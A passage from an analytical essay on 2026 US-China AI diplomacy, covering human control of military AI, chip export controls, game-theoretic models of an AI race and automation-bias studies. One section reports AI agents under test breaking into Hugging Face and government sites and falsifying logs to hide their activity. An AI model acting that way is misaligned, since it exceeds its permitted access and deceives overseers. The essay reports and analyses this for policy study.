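| Purpose of the talks | Reduce shared risks, avoid misunderstanding, compare testing methods | Guard against safety risks, prevent misuse and abuse |
| Human control | Humans take part in military decisions, and AI does not act alone in "major military actions" | "AI always remains under human control", with no separate rule for the military |
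| Rules | Trump opposes global regulation but is open to joint safeguards | Xi wants closer communication and coordination |
| Advanced chips | Export controls help keep the American lead | Beijing opposes the latest controls |

The two accounts are compatible, because Xi's phrase is broad enough to include Bessent's rule. Beijing may have agreed to the rule without mentioning it. But the Chinese government has not publicly promised anything about military decisions beyond its 2024 nuclear pledge, and it could later deny having promised more.

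VOA reported that the understanding was in no written statement released after the talks. The leaders were able to agree on a written text, since on the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising talks on nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries all published the declaration, with little difference except the order of the names. Its four points, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), also cover the United Nations, oil and the International Criminal Court, but not AI. The declaration also omits the 2024 pledge on nuclear decisions, though a paragraph on nuclear risk would have been the obvious place to renew it and bring in Russia.

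Bessent's statements differ on which military decisions require human involvement. He told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would include even the smallest targeting decision. He then spoke only of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". A general who ordered an attack and left the rest to machines would meet the last standard but not the first. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still have to settle what counts as "major" and how much human involvement is enough, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out.

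"Involved" is also a weak standard. A chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship even though humans were involved throughout, so any of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding would have allowed it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

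In his speech at the summit that week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but he also called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements, and said, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." Back in Washington on 20 November, he said the United States and China could establish safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". These statements are compatible if he wants a few modest safeguards between the two leading powers and nothing that a wider body could enforce. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that both presidents agreed to such a deal but gives no details, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither Bessent's remarks to CNBC nor the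 Chinese account.

The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

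Bessent, the American official most closely associated with coordination on AI, saw no conflict between the chip rule and the understanding on military AI. He told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A week before the summit he had also pressed to hold China back, complaining that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict chips. These positions are consistent if he fears both accidents and a Chinese lead, but they also suggest that he would resist any safeguard that reduced the United States' advantage.

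### Did AI agents that broke out of tests change minds?

During the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly reached systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. In the best-known case, in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs, which made their activity harder to trace. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI's agents also entered several US government websites, and similar reports followed about other laboratories, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

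These incidents make the control motive easier for ministers to take seriously, because they don't have to believe a forecast about superintelligence to see that an agent can leave a test and enter a foreign government's network. The incidents also give states a reason to warn each other of accidents. An incident channel is close to what states would design for that purpose, and Washington proposed one about two months after the Hugging Face attack.

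But the incidents can't have started the talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue, before the summer's incidents became public, and American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. The governments also didn't mention the incidents in the sentences on AI that they published in September. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so the idea didn't originate at the summit.

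The incidents probably influenced the form of the agreement more than the decision to have one. In May the two sides had agreed only to a dialogue, and by September they had added a channel for reporting accidents. This is an inference from timing. Records showing that American officials had planned the channel before July would undermine this inference, and a Chinese complaint about an agent on its own networks would strengthen it considerably.

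The incidents did not persuade Trump to regulate. Weeks before the summit he had asked American companies not to slow down, to stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. His remark about the Department of Justice implies that he saw the danger as a matter for prosecutors after a company had caused harm. If AI agents inside government websites persuaded him to accept only a telephone line, it would probably take a much worse accident to make him accept a limit on development.

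### Warnings from the laboratories

The leaders of some AI companies have asked governments to do far more. On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for shared international rules at the UN Security Council. Amodei wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which weakens the usual claim that a company in a race cannot slow down. Roytburg describes the regime they want as extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace at the frontier.

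In an essay published on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called on researchers to leave what he called the default path. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had taken a more relaxed view in September. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared Wang's essay and demanded that Congress pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

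Governments have reason to discount these warnings. Roytburg points out that the rules Amodei and Altman propose are easiest for a few rich companies to meet. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same session of the Security Council that the greater danger was a handful of companies and countries controlling AI. When his staff tried to use closed American models against the agents attacking them, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead. Still, the warnings are not simply advertising, because a company that says it will slow down risks losing business to its competitors.

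The AI companies do not seem to have caused the September agreement directly, since Bessent had raised the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Amodei and Altman spoke. Their companies may have privately urged officials to set up the channel, and weeks of public warnings would have made it easier to defend, but the White House accepted only the smallest of the companies' requests.

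### Trade, prestige and votes

A government that wanted a successful summit for other reasons might have said much the same about AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September meeting also produced an agreement that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and a promise of better communication between the two militaries. The AI channel could be a sincere precaution or one more item to announce. Holding the first talks within trade negotiations suggests that both sides saw AI at least partly as something to bargain over. One of Xi's main requests in September was looser chip controls, and Washington has a harder time refusing chips to a safety partner than to an enemy.

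Trump also had voters to consider. His party lost ground in the November midterm elections, particularly in farming states, and in Shenzhen he said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought both sides might start with farm goods, which he saw as relatively easy compared with AI and chips, to show results and build trust (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Soybeans would have been a safer choice if Trump had only wanted a quick success, although a vague, unwritten understanding on AI was not very difficult either.

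The talks brought Xi prestige. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to poorer states as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Xi could appear responsible by calling for human control while Trump mocked regulation. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, linked the issue to trade at the Security Council, warning that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Trump gained some prestige too, since he could describe a world with only two serious AI powers and himself leading the stronger one.

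Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, and his view fits the record well. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks both countries are reluctant to make concessions because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

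It is possible to be more exact about how much official words reveal. Take two simplified governments, one that fears losing control of AI and one that doesn't. After hearing a statement, an observer should revise the odds that the government has this fear as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | fear) / P(statement | no fear)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is frightened of AI. A frightened government would call for human control 95% of the time, but one that wanted chips or prestige might do so 80% of the time. Because these rates are so close, hearing the call should raise the observer's estimate only to 54%. Now suppose the government opens its leading laboratory to foreign inspectors. If a frightened government would do that 30% of the time and any other only 1%, the estimate should rise to 97%. These figures are invented, and real governments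 have mixed motives, but under most plausible numbers an act that requires sacrifice would still be much stronger evidence than a statement that is easy to make.

By this test, outsiders can learn very little from Xi's phrase. Roytburg notes how closely it matched the language of speakers at the Security Council the day before, but China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, had already called for AI to always remain under human control. He would probably have used the phrase in Washington and Shenzhen whether or not the summer's incidents had frightened him. He may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell that from his repeating it.

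Trump's admission that "we have to be careful" is better evidence, because it goes against his usual argument. His administration's proposal of a formal channel with Beijing is also better evidence, because the administration says publicly that it wants no new controls. But Washington would give up almost nothing by opening the channel, whereas the chip rule angered China just before a summit that Trump wanted to go well. On present evidence, the American government will accept some diplomatic trouble to stay ahead in AI, but has not yet given up any part of its lead to make AI safer.

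Trump and Xi could soon produce better evidence. Trump told Fox News that Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for the two men to meet. They could use the meeting to write down what they agreed in Shenzhen and define "major". Trade may well crowd this out, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January.

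## When does the fear of losing control outweigh the wish to win?

A government that fears losing control of AI will still race if it thinks the danger is small enough and the prize is large enough. The amount of danger that would stop it depends on what its rival is doing. It might consider a race too dangerous but still be willing to cheat on a rival that had already stopped.

### A race between two states

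Suppose two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it 0. If both hold back, each gets 40, because they stay independent and keep the benefits of weaker AI. A catastrophe in which nobody controls the AI is worth −100 to both. Its probability is p, which we assume for now is the same whether one state races or both do.

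If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth

(1 − p) × 50 − p × 100 = 50 − 150p

to each of them. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it can expect

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 100 = 100 − 200p.

The state that held back gets −100p, since it loses the race and would suffer in the catastrophe anyway.

Mutual restraint is better than mutual racing once p is above 6.7%, where 40 is greater than 50 − 150p. But cheating on a restrained rival is worthwhile until p reaches 30%, where 100 − 200p falls to 40.

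| What happens | Value to a state | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| It races alone | 100 − 200p | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Both race | 50 − 150p | 42.5 | 20 | −10 |
| Only its rival races | −100p | −5 | −20 | −40 |

Below 6.7%, the states have no common interest in a deal, because each would rather race. Between 6.7% and 30%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. A government in this position can sincerely want a treaty and still plan to break it, so the treaty would need inspections and penalties.

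When p is above 30%, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a hare. Each state now prefers to hold back, provided it expects the other to do the same. If p is just above the threshold, at 31%, a state should hold back only if it is about 95% sure that its rival will too. At 40%, being 60% sure is enough.

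If a state knows that its rival is racing, fear of catastrophe does not make it hold back. The rival's project exposes both states to the catastrophe anyway, and a state that joins the race at least has a chance of winning. Racing is worth 50 − 150p and holding back −100p, so racing is better by 50 × (1 − p), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would lower the two thresholds to about 1% and 5.5% but would not change this result.

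People who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually mean that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. The argument does show that a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, but this is as true in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma. To know whether a deal could work, a government must ask what it would do if the rival stopped.

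The result also requires that joining the race not make catastrophe much more likely. If one state racing alone creates a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a second state's entry would raise it above about 47%, the second state does better to stay out and lose. Few governments are likely to believe that their own entry would raise the risk that much.

### What happens when the prize grows

More capable AI would make winning worth more. If the prize doubles to 200 and everything else stays the same, mutual racing is worth 100 − 200p and racing alone is worth 200 − 300p. The threshold for mutual racing rises from 6.7% to 30%, and the threshold for racing alone rises from 30% to 53%.

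If two governments both put p at 35% and the prize is 100, they are in a stag hunt and could probably keep an agreement with modest inspections. Raising the prize to 200 puts them back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they are as afraid as before. The same increase would take two governments that put p at 20% from a prisoner's dilemma to having no common interest in a deal. Growing capability therefore weakens the control motive unless perceived danger rises with it.

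For a prize W, the thresholds are

mutual restraint beats mutual racing: p > (W/2 − 40) / (W/2 + 100)

cheating stops paying: p > (W − 40) / (W + 100).

Both thresholds approach 100% as the prize, W, grows. The prize has no obvious limit, but a state can hardly lose more than everything, so the size of the catastrophe probably won't grow as fast. A treaty that offers its members only safety will therefore become harder to keep as AI improves. The value of restraint might grow as fast as the prize if states that held back still shared in medical and economic advances from safer AI. If this raised the value of mutual restraint to 80, the thresholds with a prize of 200 would be 10% and 40%.

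### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Several writers think the danger rises with the prize. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the advocates' premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that if these premises are true, a race would be disastrous.

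They argue that the leader is most likely to lose control of its AI in the same scenario that would give it a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up, steal the technology or intervene. The leader could pull far enough ahead only if its systems improved extremely fast, perhaps through an intelligence recursion. But then researchers would have very little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on systems so much more capable.

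This is a good reason to expect W and p to rise together, but it concerns the actual danger, and governments act on the danger they perceive. A minister would hear from his generals that superintelligence would be decisive, and he could easily accept this while regarding the difficulty of controlling it as a problem for engineers.

Katzke and Futerman also think a race could cause a war, because a rival might attack a state's superintelligence project before it was finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The state could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be very hard to hide. If the rival held off because it expected to win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the system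 could use it to stage a coup.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a state can race and lose, since at most one state can win and the United States has no guarantee of being the one. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over apparently harmless computing. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This might prevent a war, but a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't fear losing control of it.

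### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the game they think advocates of racing have in mind, then revise it one argument at a time. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters.

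| What happens | Advocates' view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Critics of racing assign a lower value to a mutual race because they think its advocates consider too few of the dangers. Better engineering might stop an AI system from pursuing goals nobody gave it, but it wouldn't by itself stop the system's owners from using it to seize power, or prevent competition from gradually pushing people to hand their decisions to machines. Racing also leaves less time for that engineering. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Researchers can also test whether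 a system is dangerous, but testing is of little use if nobody is willing to stop development when a system turns out to be dangerous.

Next they lower the value of racing alone, because being first may not bring dominance. A state might need a lead of many steps over its rivals, who could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. In the invented game, cutting the prize from 100 to 60 lowers the point at which cheating stops being worthwhile from 30% to 12.5%. A government can therefore come to prefer restraint because it expects less from victory, even if it is no more afraid than before.

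After these revisions, racing alone and mutual restraint are still tied at 3. The game becomes a stag hunt only when *Against racing to AGI* raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperating states can reduce the dangers and might become less likely to fight. The higher value may be right if states share safety research and help each other prepare for more advanced AI. A promise only to stop large training runs would bring fewer of these benefits, and states would be more tempted to cheat.

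The second column lowers the value of a race between both states but leaves racing alone at 4, although a state that raced alone could also lose control of what it built. Counting that risk too could reduce the temptation to cheat. Much of the case against racing, however, concerns dangers specific to competition, such as haste and secrecy. These dangers make a deal more valuable, but they are a weaker reason not to cheat, because a state that secretly resumed work while its rival held back might expect to proceed carefully. A government will still be tempted to cheat unless it believes that superintelligence is dangerous even when developed without haste.

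Katzke and Futerman also conclude that states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This low threshold fits their view that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. In the invented game, the threshold is 60% when p is 40%, so their example may make trust look much easier than it is.

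The difference comes mainly from their assumption that states try to survive and have no wish to expand. Such a state gains nothing by beating a rival that has stopped, which is like setting the prize at 40 in the invented game. Even a tiny danger then makes cheating unattractive. The danger has to be much larger to deter a government that wants supremacy or enormous wealth for its own sake. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that his government wants more than survival.

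Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a state interested only in survival could still choose to race. American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, and they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. They race because they prefer a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance. An agreement could change their minds if it reduced the chance of a Chinese breakthrough to below 10%. It wouldn't have to eliminate cheating, but the safer the officials believed their own project was, the better the inspections would have to be.

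Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this, because the project's data centres would be easy to spot. A government could also keep those data centres separate from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors would learn fewer secrets. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that smaller or scattered training runs would weaken their case.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, also finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. None of these models can support a much stronger claim, because they show what governments would do if they held certain beliefs, not whether governments hold them.

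### Is it safer to know how far a rival has got?

In the games so far, the danger is fixed, but in practice states can affect it by choosing how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the founding model of that choice.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

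Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

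se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first advanced AI when none knows its own capability or its rivals'. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the chance of disaster is 1 − s for the winner's choice of s. In equilibrium, every team chooses s = μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety in deciding who wins, and e is how much each team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If μ/(ne) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. For two bitter rivals, with e and μ both equal to 1, s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%.

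Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams. The leader can therefore be careful when it is far ahead, but will drop most of its precautions when a rival is just behind.

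This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants Washington and Beijing to be open about their progress. Chris McGuire describes the United States as ahead, but China as close enough to believe it can catch up. That is roughly the situation in which, according to the model, the leader has the most reason to cut corners.

The result is less paradoxical than it looks, however. The safest case, in which no team knows even its own capability, is hardly available to laboratories that test their models constantly. The realistic comparison is between knowing only one's own capability and also knowing the rival's. In the table's examples, also knowing the rival's capability leaves the danger unchanged between bitter enemies and reduces it between milder ones. With full enmity and a larger μ, which makes skill matter more than risk-taking, this knowledge slightly increases the danger.

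The teams in this model also have no agreement, so they cannot use information to check compliance with one. An inspector who reported only that a laboratory was below an agreed limit would give its rival little reason to speed up, but reporting exactly how close the laboratory was to a breakthrough might start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of risky technology races, finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This suggests that diplomacy could make a race somewhat safer by making defeat less frightening, even if it does nothing to limit AI.

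### Why a government might race anyway

A government could understand these arguments and still decide to race, because it thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind. Suppose losing the race is worth −100, the same as a catastrophe, instead of 0. Mutual racing is then worth −100p, so mutual restraint is better at any level of p, and the two states always have a common interest in a deal. But the value of cheating on a restrained rival hasn't changed, and cheating is still better than restraint until p reaches 30%. Fear of losing therefore makes governments want an agreement more, but it also makes it worse to be the one who is cheated.

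The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control is itself a reason to race. In his view, the United States could use a comfortable lead to work on safety for some months while its rivals were still behind, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Others add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need to use them to make the next ones safe. A pause might therefore delay safety research too.

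This argument is serious because a small lead held by a careful laboratory is probably safer than an even race, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this. But the leader has to use the lead to make its AI safer. It must also get far enough ahead to have time for this without frightening its rival into an attack, and Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would allow it. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use the time as Aschenbrenner hoped, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe.

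Each government can also believe that it is the more careful one. Suppose each thinks its own project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 50% chance. The average is 30%, the point at which neither would gain by cheating if both projects were equally dangerous. But each now values racing alone at 80 and an agreement at 40, so both are strongly tempted to cheat, and each would be horrified to learn that the other had. Agreeing that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't help much if each side thinks the danger comes mainly from the other's project.

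A government might also race because it is sure that its rival already is. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this isn't certain, and takes no position on what a state should do if it were. It also argues that a state which starts racing may persuade its rival to do the same. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. American hawks can fairly answer that a secret project would leave few public signs. But if the story is false and Washington acts on it, two states in a stag hunt could end up racing when both would have preferred to stop.

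### How large do people think the danger is?

These thresholds matter more because people disagree about p. The largest survey cited in this debate questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of respondents saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A system could seek power and fail to get it, so this figure doesn't measure p directly. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, came closer to p when they asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more.

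With a risk estimate of 10%, the invented game is a prisoner's dilemma when the prize is 100, and the players have no common interest in a deal when the prize is 200. A government could therefore accept a fairly worried AI researcher's view and still have good reason to race. It might not stop even if it accepted Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

Surveys also don't quite measure p, the chance of catastrophe if states race. A respondent who says 10% is usually averaging over futures in which governments are careful and futures in which they are not. Someone who thinks racing is much more dangerous than careful development could give a moderate answer and still put p above 30%. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of how governments behave under pressure, and there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and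 thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if we assume that we cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues, who think he uses this to discount the threat, reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is correct, but it doesn't help a minister judge whether the probability of the threat is 1% or 40%, and the choice of policy depends on which it is.

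American and Chinese leaders have described the danger in words that fit a wide range of numbers. Trump's remark that AI is "almost completely good" suggests a low p, and his slogan suggests a very large prize. Someone who held both views would have little reason to accept a limit on development. Xi has called for human control, which is compatible with almost any p.

If the two governments disagree about the risk of losing control, the one that fears it less determines whether they race. Suppose Washington puts that risk, p, at 5% and Beijing puts it at 35%, and the prize is worth 100. Washington values a mutual race at 42.5 and an agreement at 40, so it refuses to stop. Beijing values the race at −2.5 and would much rather have the agreement, but it races too because that is the best reply to a rival that races.

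## Who is in control when AI advises, plans and acts?

Two governments could make the same promise to keep humans in charge of their armed forces even if one put the risk of losing control of AI at 5% and the other at 35%. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding as roughly this kind of promise. If the pledge were simply that a human must be involved in every major military decision, what it protects would depend on the role each government gives its AI, and a government could change that role without breaking the pledge.

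### One pledge in four roles

Suppose a rival's navy begins a large exercise around a disputed island. A defence minister has to judge whether the exercise is cover for a blockade and decide whether to strike first.

As an adviser, an AI system might sift 40,000 intercepted messages and satellite images overnight and show the minister twelve of them. The pledge allows this because she still makes the decision, but no human chose the evidence she bases it on. If the system leaves out a message in which an enemy captain tells his wife he will be home by Friday, the minister won't know to ask for it.

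As a planner, the system drafts three ways of attacking the fleet and warns that the ships will scatter in forty minutes. The pledge forbids it to choose among the three itself. But it could leave out other options, such as waiting or telephoning the rival's capital, and her staff might not have time to add them.

Now suppose she approves a limited operation to keep the sea lanes open, and the system carries it out. It starts by jamming radars. Over the next nine hours, it responds to enemy moves by disabling a port, then disabling a power station, and finally sinking a ship. Her one approval covers all of this unless somebody treats the sinking as a new major decision, and the system would have to pause before the sinking for them to do that.

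A system that initiates action seems to break the pledge, since nobody orders the attack. But if, months earlier, the minister signed standing instructions to respond to any attempt to close the strait, her lawyers could argue that signing was the major decision and that everything afterwards was minor. Two such systems could reach open war without any step that anyone would have called major.

| Role of the AI | What the pledge rules out | What it permits | What the minister still controls |
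|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Nothing | AI chooses the evidence she sees | The decision, given that evidence |
| Planner | AI picks the plan | AI writes every option and sets the deadline | The choice among those options |
| Executor | AI starts the operation without approval | AI changes targets and methods after one approval | The start, and a halt if she notices in time |
| Initiator | An attack that no human ever authorised | AI attacks under instructions written months earlier | The instructions, and the power to withdraw them |

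A government could move from the first row to the last over ten years and truthfully report each year that it was keeping its promise.

American nuclear policy goes further than this pledge. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) quotes Pentagon guidance from 2024 that requires a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the rule to AI that only gives advice. The guidance does not specify what the human must be able to do.

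Erskine and Miller ask whether a leader would understand or could control the loop, and whether there would be only one loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own AI system. A president could face conflicting AI assessments during a crisis. Disagreement between the systems might be healthy if it prompted questions. It would be worse if several agencies had bought the same commercial model and the president mistook their shared error for independent confirmation.

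Diplomats have paid much less attention to AI that advises leaders than to AI in weapons. Erskine and Miller think this is partly because advisory AI doesn't kill anyone directly, although it may help start a war. Governments also use it in secret, and they are unlikely to accept foreign rules about how they deliberate. Other states would therefore find AI's advisory role the hardest to observe, and it is also the role that any pledge about "decisions" covers least.

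### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Human involvement protects a state only if the humans notice when the system is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to machine advice in a security task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then judged ten aircraft with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

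Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Trust in AI seems to rise with a little knowledge and fall with a lot. But changing an answer was a mistake only if the advice was wrong. The participants were also members of the public, though Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason why military staff would perform this task differently.

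The follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), did find a difference. It gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
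|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for governments because it suggests that officers can learn to trust a system about as much as it deserves. But Kahn and colleagues could not show that training made the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, although the predicted rates account for this.

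Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, perhaps because they were confident in their first answers. Rejecting good advice can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it. A pledge to keep humans involved would not have prevented this.

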